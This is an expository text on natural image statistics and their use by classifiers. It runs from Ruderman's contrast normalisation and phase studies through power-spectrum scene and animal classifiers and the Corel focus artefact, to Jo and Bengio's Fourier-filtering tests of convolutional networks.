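Ruderman and Bialek found a possible explanation for the heavy tails of image histograms by looking at music. Their histogram of the sound amplitudes in five minutes of *The Blue Danube* was almost exactly exponential. Quiet passages contribute many values near zero, and loud passages contribute the extremes. Photographs similarly combine low-contrast regions, such as sky or smooth rock, with high-contrast regions, such as foliage.

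Mixing regions like these produces heavy tails even if each region is perfectly Gaussian. When the variance v differs from region to region, the kurtosis of the mixture is

$$3\,\frac{\langle v^2\rangle}{\langle v\rangle^2}$$

where the angle brackets denote averages over the picture. If 90% of a picture has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 10% has a standard deviation of 5, the kurtosis is about 16.5. That is close to what Huang and Mumford measured for neighbour differences.

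To undo the mixing, Ruderman and Bialek turned down the volume in loud regions and turned it up in quiet ones. They subtracted the mean of the surrounding block from each pixel's log contrast φ and divided by the block's standard deviation:

$$\psi(x)=\frac{\phi(x)-\bar\phi(x)}{\sigma(x)}$$

With blocks of 5 by 5 pixels, the histogram of ψ was nearly Gaussian. The distribution of gradient sizes, which measure how steeply brightness changes, was also close to the Rayleigh distribution that Gaussian pixels would give. None of the linear filters tested had achieved this.

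Part of the improvement is arithmetic, because ψ cannot exceed about 4.9 in any picture if the block includes the pixel itself, which rules out very long tails. The local standard deviations are better evidence that photographs have regions of high and low contrast. When Ruderman displayed them as a picture, they traced the borders of objects, while the normalised picture looked almost like noise. The logs of the local variances had nearly the same histogram as the original log contrasts, and their power spectrum had the same slope at low frequencies. Ruderman then normalised the variances in turn, using 11 by 11 blocks, and got much the same result, but did not have enough data for a third round.

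*Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control* (Schwartz and Simoncelli, 2001) showed that the magnitudes of different filters' outputs are also related. It compared two filters with different orientations and positions. Their outputs were uncorrelated, but when one was large, whether positive or negative, the other varied more widely. The effect was strong in natural images and negligible in white noise, so the filters did not cause it. Dividing each squared output by a weighted sum of its neighbours' squared outputs, plus a constant, removed most of the dependence.

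### Reducing photographs to black and white

The slope of the power spectrum changes little even when pixel intensities are altered much more drastically than this. Ruderman's black-and-white test, described earlier, reduced the histogram to two bars but raised η by only 0.01, no more than the error of the original measurement. Ruderman had also found the same scaling in raw luminance as in its log. The type of scene had a much larger effect, with η at about −0.3 for beach pictures, roughly 0.5 below the woodland value.

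Lakhal, Darmon and colleagues (2023), in *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images*, take nearly the opposite view. They expect the power spectrum to be extremely sensitive to non-linear changes in the histogram, even ones that keep the greys in order and leave the picture looking the same, but they present no measurement of this.

Turning every pixel either black or white can add power at new frequencies. A pattern of smoothly varying stripes, for example, has all its power at one frequency. The conversion turns the stripes into hard-edged bars, which also have power at three, five and seven times that frequency, at 1/9, 1/25 and 1/49 of the power of the main component. A photograph already has hard edges and power at all frequencies, so the conversion adds less.

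The effect of splitting an image into black and white at its average intensity can be calculated exactly for Gaussian noise, which gives a rough idea of what stays the same in photographs. A correlation of ρ between two pixels becomes (2/π) arcsin ρ. For weakly correlated pixels, this is about 0.64ρ whatever the distance between them, so the correlation still falls off with distance at the same exponent. But a correlation of 0.95 between close neighbours drops to 0.80, which changes the finest detail.

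Ruderman's test shows only that the average slope over a set of photographs is robust. It gives little information about the spectrum of a single photograph, and a classifier's input is a single photograph. Batterman and Woodward quote Ruderman's caveat that reassigning pixel values at random would destroy the correlations, and that similar values probably have to stay similar for the result to hold.

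### What the camera and the file change

Intensity histograms and neighbour differences are much easier to disturb than the slope. For example, doubling the exposure adds the same constant to every log luminance, which leaves the log differences unchanged but doubles the differences between linear values. It also pushes some pixels past the camera's maximum. These saturated pixels all receive the same top value, so the histogram gets a spike at its bright end and the differences inside the overexposed area become zero. Ruderman discarded pictures in which more than about 1% of the pixels were saturated, a rule that would exclude many holiday photos with a white sky.

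The gamma curve makes the size of an edge depend on its brightness. The table shows the step at the edge of a shadow that halves the light, for a bright surface and a dark one.

| Scale | From 50% to 25% of maximum light | From 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Log luminance | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Linear values, 0 to 255 | 64 | 2.6 |
| Gamma-coded sRGB values, 0 to 255 | 51 | 13 |

The two edges are equal in log luminance, but on the linear scale the difference across the bright one is 25 times as large. Gamma coding reduces this ratio to about four. A histogram of differences computed from JPEG values therefore depends on overall brightness as well as scene contrast, so Huang and Mumford's figures don't apply to it directly. Rounding to 256 levels also turns many tiny differences into exact zeros.

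Blur reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels. Sensor noise increases them and brings their heavy-tailed distribution closer to a Gaussian. If independent Gaussian noise adds as much variance to the differences as the scene does, a kurtosis of 17.4 falls to about 6.6. A photograph taken in dim light can therefore have a more Gaussian histogram of differences than one of the same room in daylight.

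JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and, as Ruderman notes, codes them as if they were independent. It describes each block as a sum of waves, stores the waves coarsely and often drops the weakest fine ones, which smooths out small differences between pixels. The blocks may not match at their borders, so strong compression leaves small jumps every eight pixels. These jumps depend on the compression settings and on where the block grid falls on the picture, and can indicate where a file came from.

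Shrinking a picture by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels keeps about 76% of the contrast by Ruderman's rule, and the shape of the histogram barely changes. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel falls to a quarter, so a shrunken photograph is cleaner than one of the same size straight from the camera. Enlarging a picture adds no detail, and the new pixels are unusually predictable because the software computes them from their neighbours.

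All of these effects are strongest at fine scales. Lakhal and colleagues divided a photograph of the Okavango Delta in Botswana into fifteen patches, some with sky and some with trees or scrub. At low frequencies, the power in every patch fell with an exponent of about 2. At high frequencies, camera calibration, blur and later processing determined the shape of the spectrum, whatever the patch contained. Two collections of similar scenes can therefore differ at high frequencies, and a classifier can use this difference if different classes come from different collections.

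### Phase and recognisable shape

The heavy tails depend on phase. If the waves in a picture had random phases, each filter output would be a sum of many unrelated contributions, so its distribution would be nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. In a photograph, many waves line up at an edge and produce a large output there, while they mostly cancel on smooth surfaces.

Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) showed how differently phase and amplitude affect what people see. When they kept the phase of every wave in a picture but gave all the waves equal amplitude, the result looked like a noisy version of the original with the fine detail emphasised. A picture made from the amplitudes alone, with every phase set to zero, was a small bright spot on a dark background.

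The phase-only picture gives every wave the same amplitude. Because amplitude in a photograph falls roughly as 1/f, this is much like multiplying each wave by its frequency, which strengthens fine detail but leaves the waves lined up at the same edges. Simoncelli and Olshausen give a closely related example, a photograph with its average falloff in amplitude removed, in which lines and contours are still obvious. Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, reviewed similar results for speech and crystal structure.

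A more direct comparison combines the phases of one photograph with the amplitudes of another. When Piotrowski and Campbell did this in 1982, people generally recognised the photograph that had supplied the phases. *Amplitude swapping*, in the ImagePhaseCongruency software guide, repeats the demonstration with a lighthouse and a mandrill and describes the same general rule.

The swap favours phase, though, because most photographs have a similar falloff in amplitude, so exchanging their amplitudes changes little, whereas their phases have almost nothing in common. When the amplitudes differ sharply, the result can reverse. ImagePhaseCongruency gives the example of textures whose power is concentrated at a few frequencies. In a picture of evenly spaced fence posts, nearly all the variation lies in a handful of waves. Combining those amplitudes with the phases of a face produces strong stripes,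 because the waves that would outline the face are too weak to see. Oppenheim and colleagues also warned that details of the amplitude spectrum could obliterate important features in some pictures.

Amplitude can also contain information about shape. *Signal Reconstruction from Phase* (Hayes, Lim and Oppenheim, 1980) gives conditions under which the phases alone determine a signal, and similar conditions under which the amplitudes alone do. It helps, for example, to know that the picture is surrounded by black. The rows 10, 6, 2, 2 and 4, 8, 8, 0 from the earlier example have the same power spectrum if each row repeats endlessly. With zeros on both sides, their spectra differ, because the product of the two end pixels is 20 in the first row and 0 in the second. A person would not recognise either row from a plot of its spectrum, but a program can still use the difference between the spectra.

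## 1999 to 2010: recognising scenes and animals from the power spectrum alone

Around 2000, vision researchers began to build classifiers whose only input was a picture's power spectrum. The power spectrum omits the phases, which carry most of what makes an object recognisable to a person. These classifiers can still do well if the classes differ in how much power their pictures have at each frequency and orientation.

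### The best rule when only the spectra differ

The simplest case is two equally common classes of Gaussian noise, with power spectra S₀(f) and S₁(f), where f stands for a frequency together with its orientation. The phases of such noise are random in both classes and give no clue to the class. The Fourier coefficients are independent of one another, apart from the mirror-image pairs, which count once. If a coefficient has average power S, the probability density of finding power P there is

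$$p(P)=\frac{1}{S}\,e^{-P/S}$$

(The few coefficients that are their own mirror images follow a slightly different formula, but they hardly matter.) Dividing the density for class 1 by the density for class 0 and taking the logarithm gives the evidence from one coefficient. Because the coefficients are independent, their evidence adds up:

$$\Lambda=\sum_f\left[\left(\frac{1}{S_0(f)}-\frac{1}{S_1(f)}\right)P(f)-\ln\frac{S_1(f)}{S_0(f)}\right]$$

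The rule that makes the fewest errors chooses class 1 whenever Λ is positive. The logarithm at the end doesn't depend on the picture, so the classifier only has to multiply the power at each frequency by a fixed weight, 1/S₀ − 1/S₁, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. The weight is positive at frequencies where class 1 has more power on average.

Suppose the classes differ only in one band of n coefficients, where the average power is 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. Every weight in the band is then 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and the threshold is n ln 2, so the rule assigns the picture to class 1 if its average power in the band exceeds 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. The power of a single coefficient has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the average over a small band is unreliable.

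| Independent coefficients | Class 0 pictures misjudged | Class 1 pictures misjudged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 16% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 0.03% | about 0.03% |

Much smaller differences in power are enough to tell two classes apart if the differences extend over more coefficients. With 1,000 coefficients, a 10% difference gives a classification error of about 7%. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has more than 32,000 independent coefficients.

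The weights also show why fine detail can matter so much to a classifier. If the spectra are A/f² and 2A/f², the weight is f²/2A, so a wave with 16 cycles per image gets 256 times the weight of a wave with one cycle. The larger weight exactly offsets the lower power, so each coefficient contributes the same amount of evidence on average. In the earlier 32-by-32-pixel example, the waves beyond a radius of 11 held only about 15% of the variance, but they make up 63% of the coefficients and would supply about 63% of the evidence.

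### Variation within a class

Real photographs of the same class have different power spectra. One forest picture may have more contrast than another, or be taken from closer up, which raises or lowers the power of many coefficients together. Averaging over more coefficients measures a picture's power more precisely, but the picture may still be unusual for its class.

In the twofold example, suppose the true power in the band also varies between pictures of the same class, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the standard deviation is one doubling, the class averages are only one standard deviation apart, and the error is at least 31% however many coefficients there are. If the standard deviation is half a doubling, the error is still at least 16%. Real photographs can vary far more than this. Among the 135 that Tolhurst, Tadmor and Chao measured, the ratio of power at 16 cycles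 per image to power at one cycle per image differs almost 50-fold between the steepest and shallowest spectra.

Dividing each spectrum by the picture's total power removes differences in overall contrast. Learning the weights from labelled pictures, instead of calculating them from two average spectra, also helps because it can give less weight to frequencies that vary a lot within a class. A common choice is linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best separates the classes relative to the spread within them.

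### Spectra of coasts, forests and streets

In *Modeling the Shape of the Scene* (2001), Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba used this approach to recognise kinds of places. They collected about 8,100 greyscale pictures, each 256 by 256 pixels, from the Corel stock photo library, a digital camera and the web. About 4,000 showed natural scenes and 3,500 showed man-made ones. The rest, such as pictures of mountain villages, were hard to assign to either group.

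They averaged the power spectra of hundreds of pictures in each of eight categories and fitted a separate power law at every orientation θ:

$$\text{average power}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\theta)}{f^{\,\alpha(\theta)}}$$

Here Γ(θ) shows which orientations are strongest, and α(θ) shows how steeply power falls along each one. The fit worked for all eight categories up to 0.35 cycles per pixel. Above that frequency, noise and sampling errors distorted the spectra. Exponents ranged from about 1 for scenes full of texture and small objects to about 3 for scenes with large objects and smooth edges.

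The categories also differed in the orientation of their edges. Buildings and roads have many straight horizontal and vertical edges, which concentrate power along the two axes of the frequency plane. An edge's power lies perpendicular to the edge, so a coast's long horizon adds power along the vertical axis, and tall buildings add power along the horizontal axis.

To classify scenes by their spectra, Oliva and Torralba first reduced each spectrum to a short list of numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation between spectra. They labelled man-made scenes −1 and natural scenes +1, then found the weights that predicted these labels with the smallest squared error. With two classes, this is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis. The weights can be drawn as a picture of the frequency plane, called the "discriminant spectral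 template". To score a scene, the classifier multiplies the scene's power at each frequency by the template's value there, sums the products and adds a constant. This rule has the same form as the best rule for Gaussian noise.

The template for naturalness had negative weights along the horizontal and vertical axes at medium and high frequencies, and positive weights for diagonals at almost all frequencies. Oliva and Torralba trained it on 2,000 clearly natural or clearly man-made scenes, and it correctly classified 93.5% of about 5,000 others. Its mistakes were consistent with these weights. Most of the misjudged natural scenes were forests with upright trunks or open landscapes with straight lines, and most of the misjudged man-made scenes were heavily textured.

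They also trained templates for other properties of a scene, and repeated everything with separate spectra for 64 overlapping regions, so that the classifier could also use information about roughly where in the picture the power was.

| Distinction | Scenes | Whole-picture spectrum | Spectra of 64 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural or man-made | all | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Open or closed | natural | 93% | 96.5% |
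| Open or closed | man-made | 94% | 96% |
| Rugged or flat ground | natural | 89% | 91% |
| Long perspective or flat view | man-made | 90% | 94% |
| Fine or coarse texture | natural | 92% | 94% |
| Fine or coarse texture | man-made | 91% | 92% |

Adding position did not improve the judgement of naturalness and improved the others by only a few points, most of all for perspective. The whole-picture template misclassified the front of one building as a long street view because the building had many slanting lines.

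Three of these properties were enough to place a scene in a category. Oliva and Torralba gave each new picture the most common label among its nearest neighbours, which was correct for 86% of pictures with whole-picture spectra and 89% with regional ones. The test was easier than it sounds because they sorted natural and man-made scenes separately, with four categories for each, so guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. They also included only pictures that at least three of four people had picked as typical of their category.

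Whether this is a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for. A horizon is part of what makes a coast look open, so a rule that detects horizons may well work on photographs from elsewhere. Oliva and Torralba presented the result as a success and as evidence that a program can recognise a place without first identifying the objects in it.

### Whether people recognise scenes this way

Oliva and Torralba's work suggested that people might also use the spectrum to grasp the gist of a scene at a glance. Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization, including the Natural/Man-made distinction*, tested whether the spectrum alone is enough for people to do this. They took 256 pictures from Oliva and Torralba's collection, 32 from each of eight categories, and randomised the phases to different degrees without changing the power. Each of 160 students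 saw a picture for 24 milliseconds, then a category name, and answered yes or no to whether the name matched the picture.

The students scored 0.97 at telling natural from man-made scenes in unaltered pictures, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With fully random phases, they scored 0.53. For students who had to judge specific categories, such as "street" or "forest", the score fell from 0.93 to 0.62. The scrambled pictures have no sharp edges, so students tended to call them natural, and this strong bias contributed to the score of 0.53. Fifteen of sixteen students judged one scrambled picture of a tall building to be a natural scene.

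The spectra of these pictures still contained the information that Oliva and Torralba's template had used to reach 93.5%. The comparison slightly favours the template, which had learned from 2,000 labelled spectra, while the students had only a short practice session. People might learn to do better with scrambled pictures, but they evidently don't start out knowing how to identify scene type from power alone.

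Of the 28 possible pairs of categories, students reliably told only two apart in both directions: coasts from tall buildings, and open country from tall buildings. Coasts and open country have mostly horizontal structure, while tall buildings have mostly vertical structure.

There is also some evidence that the spectrum influences people, even though it is not enough by itself. Loschky and Larson describe an experiment in which people recognised a beach or a city 15 to 18 milliseconds faster after glimpsing a phase-scrambled scene of the same kind. The contrast between beaches and cities is almost the same as that between coasts and tall buildings, so the two findings are compatible. In *Adaptation to statistical properties of visual scenes biases rapid categorization*, Kaping, Tzvetanov and Treue showed people artificial images with the mix of orientations typical of natural or man-made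 scenes. Viewing these images shifted how people judged real scenes afterwards. People also did equally well with upright and upside-down scenes. Rotating a picture by 180 degrees leaves its power spectrum unchanged, so this result fits a spectral cue, but it also fits many other simple features.

In *Rapid visual categorization of natural scene contexts with equalized amplitude spectrum* (2009), Joubert and colleagues gave natural and man-made scenes the same power spectrum and concluded that people may normally use the spectrum to decide faster. When they gradually scrambled the phases of these pictures, accuracy hardly changed up to 50% scrambling and then dropped rapidly to chance. Together, the experiments suggest that the spectrum helps people make some coarse distinctions slightly faster, but that they rely mainly on where the edges are.

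### From places to animals

The papers listed in MIT's *Scene recognition and the statistics of natural images* begin in 1999 with power-spectrum templates for scenes. In *Statistics of Natural Image Categories* (2003), Torralba and Oliva extended the method to objects. Using about 12,000 photographs, they again separated man-made from natural scenes (93% correct) and open from closed ones (94%). They also predicted with about 80% accuracy whether a picture contained an animal, a person or a vehicle.

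Sixteen numbers summarising the power spectrum were enough to predict whether a photograph contained an animal, as Wichmann, Rosas and Gegenfurtner (2005) note in *Rapid animal detection in natural scenes*. This result for objects is more surprising than the one for scenes, because animals have no common shape, size or texture that would give them a distinctive spectrum. The prediction could work only through things that tend to accompany an animal, such as the type of landscape or the distance from the camera.

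The power spectrum might help explain how people detect animals so quickly. In 1996 Thorpe, Fize and Marlot showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked them to respond if they saw an animal. People were usually right, and their brain activity differed between pictures with and without animals after only 150 milliseconds. If the spectrum predicts whether a photograph contains an animal, the brain might respond this quickly by checking a few simple totals instead of recognising the animal.

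Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner (2005), in *Classification of natural scenes using global image statistics*, examined which parts of the power spectrum a classifier uses to detect animals. They sorted the power in 11,000 pictures into 48 bins, from eight orientations and six frequency bands, and trained a linear discriminant to separate pictures with animals from pictures without. It was right 70% of the time, well below human accuracy. It scored 50%, which is chance, with only the lowest frequencies and 67% with only the highest. It also scored 67% with only two of the 48 bins, the horizontal and vertical orientations in the highest band. Nearly all the useful information was therefore in the finest detail, which depends heavily on focus and image processing as well as on the scene.

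### Equal spectra for every picture

To test whether people use the same cue, researchers again gave every picture the same spectrum, by averaging the power at each frequency over all the pictures, and kept each picture's own phases. A classifier given only the spectrum then gets identical input for every picture and cannot do better than chance.

Wichmann and colleagues showed people 1,476 photographs, with either their own power spectra or the average spectrum, for 13 to 167 milliseconds, followed by a mask of visual noise. People needed 20 to 30 milliseconds to reach 75% correct with either spectrum.

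A second experiment, in Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner's *Classification of natural scenes* (2006), used 400 pictures that their classifier had found either very easy or very hard. People were also faster and more accurate on the easy ones, as they would be if they used the spectrum. When the researchers equalised the spectra of these pictures, the classifier fell to chance, but people did only slightly worse and still found the same pictures easier. Something other than the spectrum, but correlated with the spectral cue, must have made those pictures easy for people.

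Equalising sometimes has a larger effect. Girard and Koenig-Robert (2011) showed nine people pairs of equalised pictures side by side in *Ultra-Rapid Categorization of Fourier-Spectrum Equalized Natural Images* and asked them to look as fast as they could at the one with an animal. They chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with about 90% in an earlier experiment with unaltered pictures. The two figures are hard to compare because Girard and Koenig-Robert deliberately included many distractor pictures with conspicuous objects. Their participants also typically looked within 172 milliseconds, compared with 228 in the earlier experiment, so they may have traded accuracy for speed.

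A monkey that did the same task is a better comparison, because it had already worked with some of the pictures in their original form. On these familiar pictures, its accuracy fell from 80% to 76% after equalising. This drop may not mean that the monkey had been using spectral differences between the classes, because giving a picture a different spectrum also adds faint patterns all over it and can make an animal harder to separate from its background.

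Timing also gives reason to doubt that people find animals through the statistics of the whole scene. Crouzet, Joubert and colleagues (2012), in *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category*, used the same kind of eye-movement task with pictures whose spectra had not been equalised. The earliest reliable eye movements came after 120 milliseconds when people looked for animals, but after 160 milliseconds when they looked for natural or man-made scenes. Natural surroundings made animals easier to find, but this advantage also appeared only at 160 milliseconds. Crouzet and colleagues ran several computer models on the pictures, including Oliva and Torralba's spatial envelope model. Every model that performed above chance did better on scenes than on objects, whereas people did better on objects.

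Human performance depends more on local shape. Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, shifted the phase of every wave by a random angle and found that people still detected animals 75% of the time when the shifts ranged up to 120 degrees either way. At that range, each wave keeps on average about 41% of its original contribution, so the main contours can survive as a faint image under the noise. Delorme, Richard and Fabre-Thorpe (2010), in *Key visual features for rapid categorization of animals in natural scenes*, tested 40 people on 400 photographs and found that it mattered whether the animal was in a typical posture, while colour and brightness made little difference to speed.

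### How photographers supplied the cue

*Animal detection in natural scenes* (Wichmann, Drewes and colleagues, 2010) confirmed that people's accuracy was essentially independent of the power spectrum. It proposed that the same pictures were nevertheless easy for both people and the classifier because of how photographers took them.

Most experiments on animal detection had used the Corel library, whose pictures came from professional photographers. A wildlife photographer typically puts the animal in the middle, focuses on it and lets the background blur, while a landscape photographer usually keeps the whole view sharp. As a result, animal pictures have less power at the highest frequencies. If the background covers 70% of a picture and blur removes nearly all of its finest detail, the power in the highest band falls by about 70%. This difference is larger than the twofold one in the earlier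 example and doesn't depend on what animals look like.

A blurred background also helps people to see the animal by separating it from its surroundings. The photographer's choice of focus therefore makes the picture easier for both people and the classifier, but only the classifier relies on the blur's effect on the power spectrum. Equalising the spectra removes that cue without removing the help to people, which matches the pattern that Drewes and colleagues had found in their 400 pictures. Wichmann and colleagues ran a third experiment whose results agreed with this explanation, though they still describe it as a hypothesis.

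*How Natural are Natural Scenes?*, by Drewes, Huebner and colleagues, provides more direct evidence by showing where in the picture the classifier finds its information. Giving the classifier the power in different parts of each picture raised its accuracy on Corel to 78%. The most useful information came from the upper half of the picture, and the centre, where the animal usually was, contributed relatively little. The upper regions of Corel's animal pictures were consistently out of focus. On a new collection of photographs from Tübingen, the useful information was instead at the centre and along the lower edge.

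The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The classifier scored 73% on the Tübingen pictures, only five points below its 78% on Corel. When Drewes and Huebner's team excluded the focus artefact, accuracy fell to 62% on the Tübingen pictures and 74% on Corel. If the artefact had been the classifier's main source of information on Corel, excluding it should have lowered accuracy there by more than four points, so other differences between the two classes in Corel probably helped as well.

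Zhu, Drewes and Gegenfurtner (2013), in *Animal Detection in Natural Images*, used a collection designed to avoid the problem. Its photographs show an animal as a small part of a large scene, so they could crop one picture with the animal and one without it from the same scene. Both pictures then have the same photographer, light and surroundings. The researchers compared 600 of these pictures with 600 from Corel.

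| Difference between animal and non-animal pictures, in standard deviations | Corel | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude spectrum, average over frequencies | 0.33 | less than 0.12 |
| Amplitude spectrum, largest difference | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Luminance | 0.21 | 0.02 |

If amplitudes follow a bell curve with the same spread in both classes, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations at a single frequency lets a classifier be right about 57% of the time, and a difference of 0.12 about 52%. The largest differences would allow 63% and 58%. The cue is therefore weak at any one frequency even in Corel, and changing how the pictures were collected removed most of it. People could still find the animals very quickly in the new pictures.

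This makes animal detection an early and unusually complete example of a shortcut. The researchers identified a statistic that differed between the classes and showed that a classifier using it failed when they removed the difference, although people could still see the animals. They also found that the way the pictures were made could plausibly explain the difference. An ordinary test on held-out Corel pictures would have revealed none of this. Part of Oliva and Torralba's scene collection also came from Corel, so photographers' habits may have helped their templates too, although a horizon or a row of buildings is harder to attribute to those habits than a blurred background is.

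However, the researchers gave the classifiers in these experiments only power spectra, so the results do not show whether a network trained on pixels would use the power spectrum when it could also learn from shapes.

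## 2017: Jo and Bengio's test of whether networks learn surface statistics

Jo and Bengio tested whether networks trained on pixels depend on the Fourier statistics of their training pictures. They filtered two standard photo collections lightly enough that people could still recognise the objects, then tested trained networks on the filtered pictures. Networks trained on the originals made more than four times as many errors on blurred versions. Jo and Bengio took this as evidence that networks learn superficial cues instead of concepts, but the experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion.

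### High test scores and easily fooled networks

By 2017 the best convolutional networks correctly named the objects in about 95% of new CIFAR-10 pictures. Yet researchers could make such networks fail with adversarial examples, which are pictures whose pixels have been changed so slightly that people barely notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural pictures but fail on unusual ones. They added that much simpler linear classifiers have the same weakness.

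Jo and Bengio proposed that a network could score well without learning any concepts because training and test photographs share superficial cues. They called these cues "surface statistical regularities", meaning image statistics that can change while people still recognise the object. A network that learned them would do well on any test set from the same source, but an adversarial change could destroy them without affecting the object. This would explain both the high scores and the fragility.

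### What the earlier image statistics support

Jo and Bengio drew on three kinds of earlier work. The first was the power law from 1987, which justifies their method because it implies that a filter can delete many high frequencies and still keep most of a picture's variation. But all photographs share the falloff this law describes, so it does not help distinguish classes.

The second was Torralba and Oliva's 2003 work on predicting objects from image statistics. Their accuracy was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, which doesn't show that such statistics could take a network to 95% with ten classes.

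The third was a 2011 study in which Pinto and colleagues placed computer-generated objects in unlikely surroundings, such as a car floating at an angle above a grassy field, to test how much various recognition methods depended on the background. Backgrounds are a more promising cue than the overall spectrum, but a low-pass filter leaves a green or blue background largely unchanged. None of this work tested whether a deep network trained on pixels used these cues.

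### Two filters

To test the idea, Jo and Bengio needed a way of changing pictures that would keep the objects recognisable, alter the image statistics, and lower a network's accuracy. They chose Fourier filtering. For a picture X, the filtered version is

$$X'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(X)\circ M\big)$$

where 𝓕 is the Fourier transform and M is a mask of ones and zeros. Multiplying by the mask entry by entry (∘) keeps some waves and deletes the others, and the inverse transform turns the result back into a picture.

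The radial mask is a low-pass filter. Jo and Bengio used a radius of 11 for CIFAR-10 and 4.25 for SVHN, a collection of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. SVHN images, like those in CIFAR-10, are in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. By the earlier estimate, the filter keeps about 85% of the variance for CIFAR-10 and 58% for SVHN.

The random mask deletes each coefficient with a probability of 10%, which removes about 102 of the 1,024 in each colour channel. Jo and Bengio drew the mask once, separately for red, green and blue, and applied it to every picture, so the same waves were always missing. Some masks visibly distorted the colours, probably in part because a mask can delete a channel's mean. The chance that at least one of the three channels loses its mean is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

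They left out MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because filtering made its digits hard to recognise.

### The error rates

Jo and Bengio trained residual networks, a standard convolutional design, with 92 and 200 layers. They trained separate networks on the original, low-pass and randomly filtered pictures, and another on all three sets together, then tested each on all three kinds of picture. The table gives the errors of the 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10. The gap is the difference between a network's lowest and highest error.

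| Training pictures | Errors on originals | Errors on low-pass | Errors on randomly filtered | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% | 18.15 |
| Low-pass | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% | 10.74 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.9% | 28.29 |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.3% | 1.88 |

The paper's headline gap of 28 points comes from the network trained on randomly filtered pictures. A network trained on ordinary photographs had a gap of 18 points.

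The pattern was similar on SVHN, but the gaps were smaller. The 200-layer network trained on originals had an error rate of 1.88% on originals and 8.31% on low-pass pictures. Training with random filtering raised the low-pass error rate to 9.85%, while training on all three sets reduced it to 4.87%.

More layers made little difference. With 92 layers, the network trained on original CIFAR-10 pictures had a gap of 20.21 points, compared with 18.15 for 200 layers. On SVHN the two gaps were 6.46 and 6.43. Jo and Bengio trained with a single random seed, so chance differences between training runs could account for the two-point improvement on CIFAR-10. They are much less likely to account for a gap of at least 18 points at both depths. Both networks were very deep, so the comparison provides little evidence about how shallow and deep networks differ.

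### What the network lost

The low-pass pictures still contained nearly all the information needed to name the objects. A network trained on them had an error rate of only 7.07%, which is 1.85 points higher than the ordinary network's 5.22% on the originals. The other 16.3 points of the ordinary network's gap must come from the mismatch between its training and test pictures.

The same subtraction gives a different result for SVHN. A network trained on low-pass digits misclassified 4.90% of them, 3 points more than the ordinary network's error rate on the originals. So nearly half of the 6.4-point gap remained even after training on filtered digits, and that part may only reflect detail the harsher filter destroyed.

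The network trained on low-pass-filtered pictures also did well on original CIFAR-10 pictures, with an error rate of 6.35%. So one rule could work on both kinds of picture, but training on the originals did not produce it. Using the fine detail lowered the error rate on originals by 1.1 percentage points, so training that only minimises errors on such pictures favours using it. This part of the result fits the shared-cue account well.

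In the table, networks also did badly when the test pictures lacked waves that had been present in training, but adding waves they had never seen did little harm. The networks trained on low-pass and randomly filtered pictures both had error rates under 6.5% on the originals, which contain all the waves missing from their training pictures. If any unfamiliar input caused errors, these networks should have done badly on the originals too. Weight decay, which Jo and Bengio used in training, may explain the difference. It steadily shrinks weights that do not help to lower the error, including those that respond only to waves absent from the training pictures.

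The ordinary network therefore depended on the waves that the filter removed, but those waves did not necessarily carry a superficial cue. A network that recognised shapes partly by their sharp edges would also fail on blurred pictures.

The filters also changed every class in the same way, so the drop in accuracy is evidence only that the network is fragile, as a drop caused by flattening every picture's falloff would be. An experimenter could test whether the network used the altered statistics to tell classes apart by giving pictures of one class the statistics of another and checking whether the network labels them as the second class. Jo and Bengio reported only overall error rates. The ordinary network was still right on about 77% of the low-pass pictures, compared with 10% for guessing, so most of its correct answers did not require the missing frequencies.

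The success of the network trained on low-pass-filtered images also doesn't show that it had learned concepts. It may have used blurry patches of colour or typical backgrounds. These survive the filter, so the experiment can't detect such shortcuts.

### Comparing the networks with people

The argument depends on people recognising the filtered objects almost as well as the originals. Jo and Bengio judged this by looking at examples and did not measure anyone's accuracy. They also warned that comparing a network with a person is unfair, because people have seen a far greater range of lighting, viewpoints and partly hidden objects.

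Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with networks in a laboratory, using larger pictures from ImageNet. They altered each picture in one of twelve ways, showed it for 200 milliseconds, and asked people to choose among sixteen categories such as "dog" or "chair", collecting 82,880 answers. People coped much better than three well-known networks with low-pass filtering, which blurs a picture. This supports Jo and Bengio's claim that blur reduces networks' accuracy more than people's, although it doesn't give the human error rate for Jo and Bengio's tiny pictures.

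The same experiments included pictures with equalised power spectra, which test more directly whether networks use the spectrum to tell classes apart. People were only slightly more accurate than the networks on these pictures. If the networks had mainly relied on each picture's power spectrum, equalising should have reduced their accuracy far more than people's.

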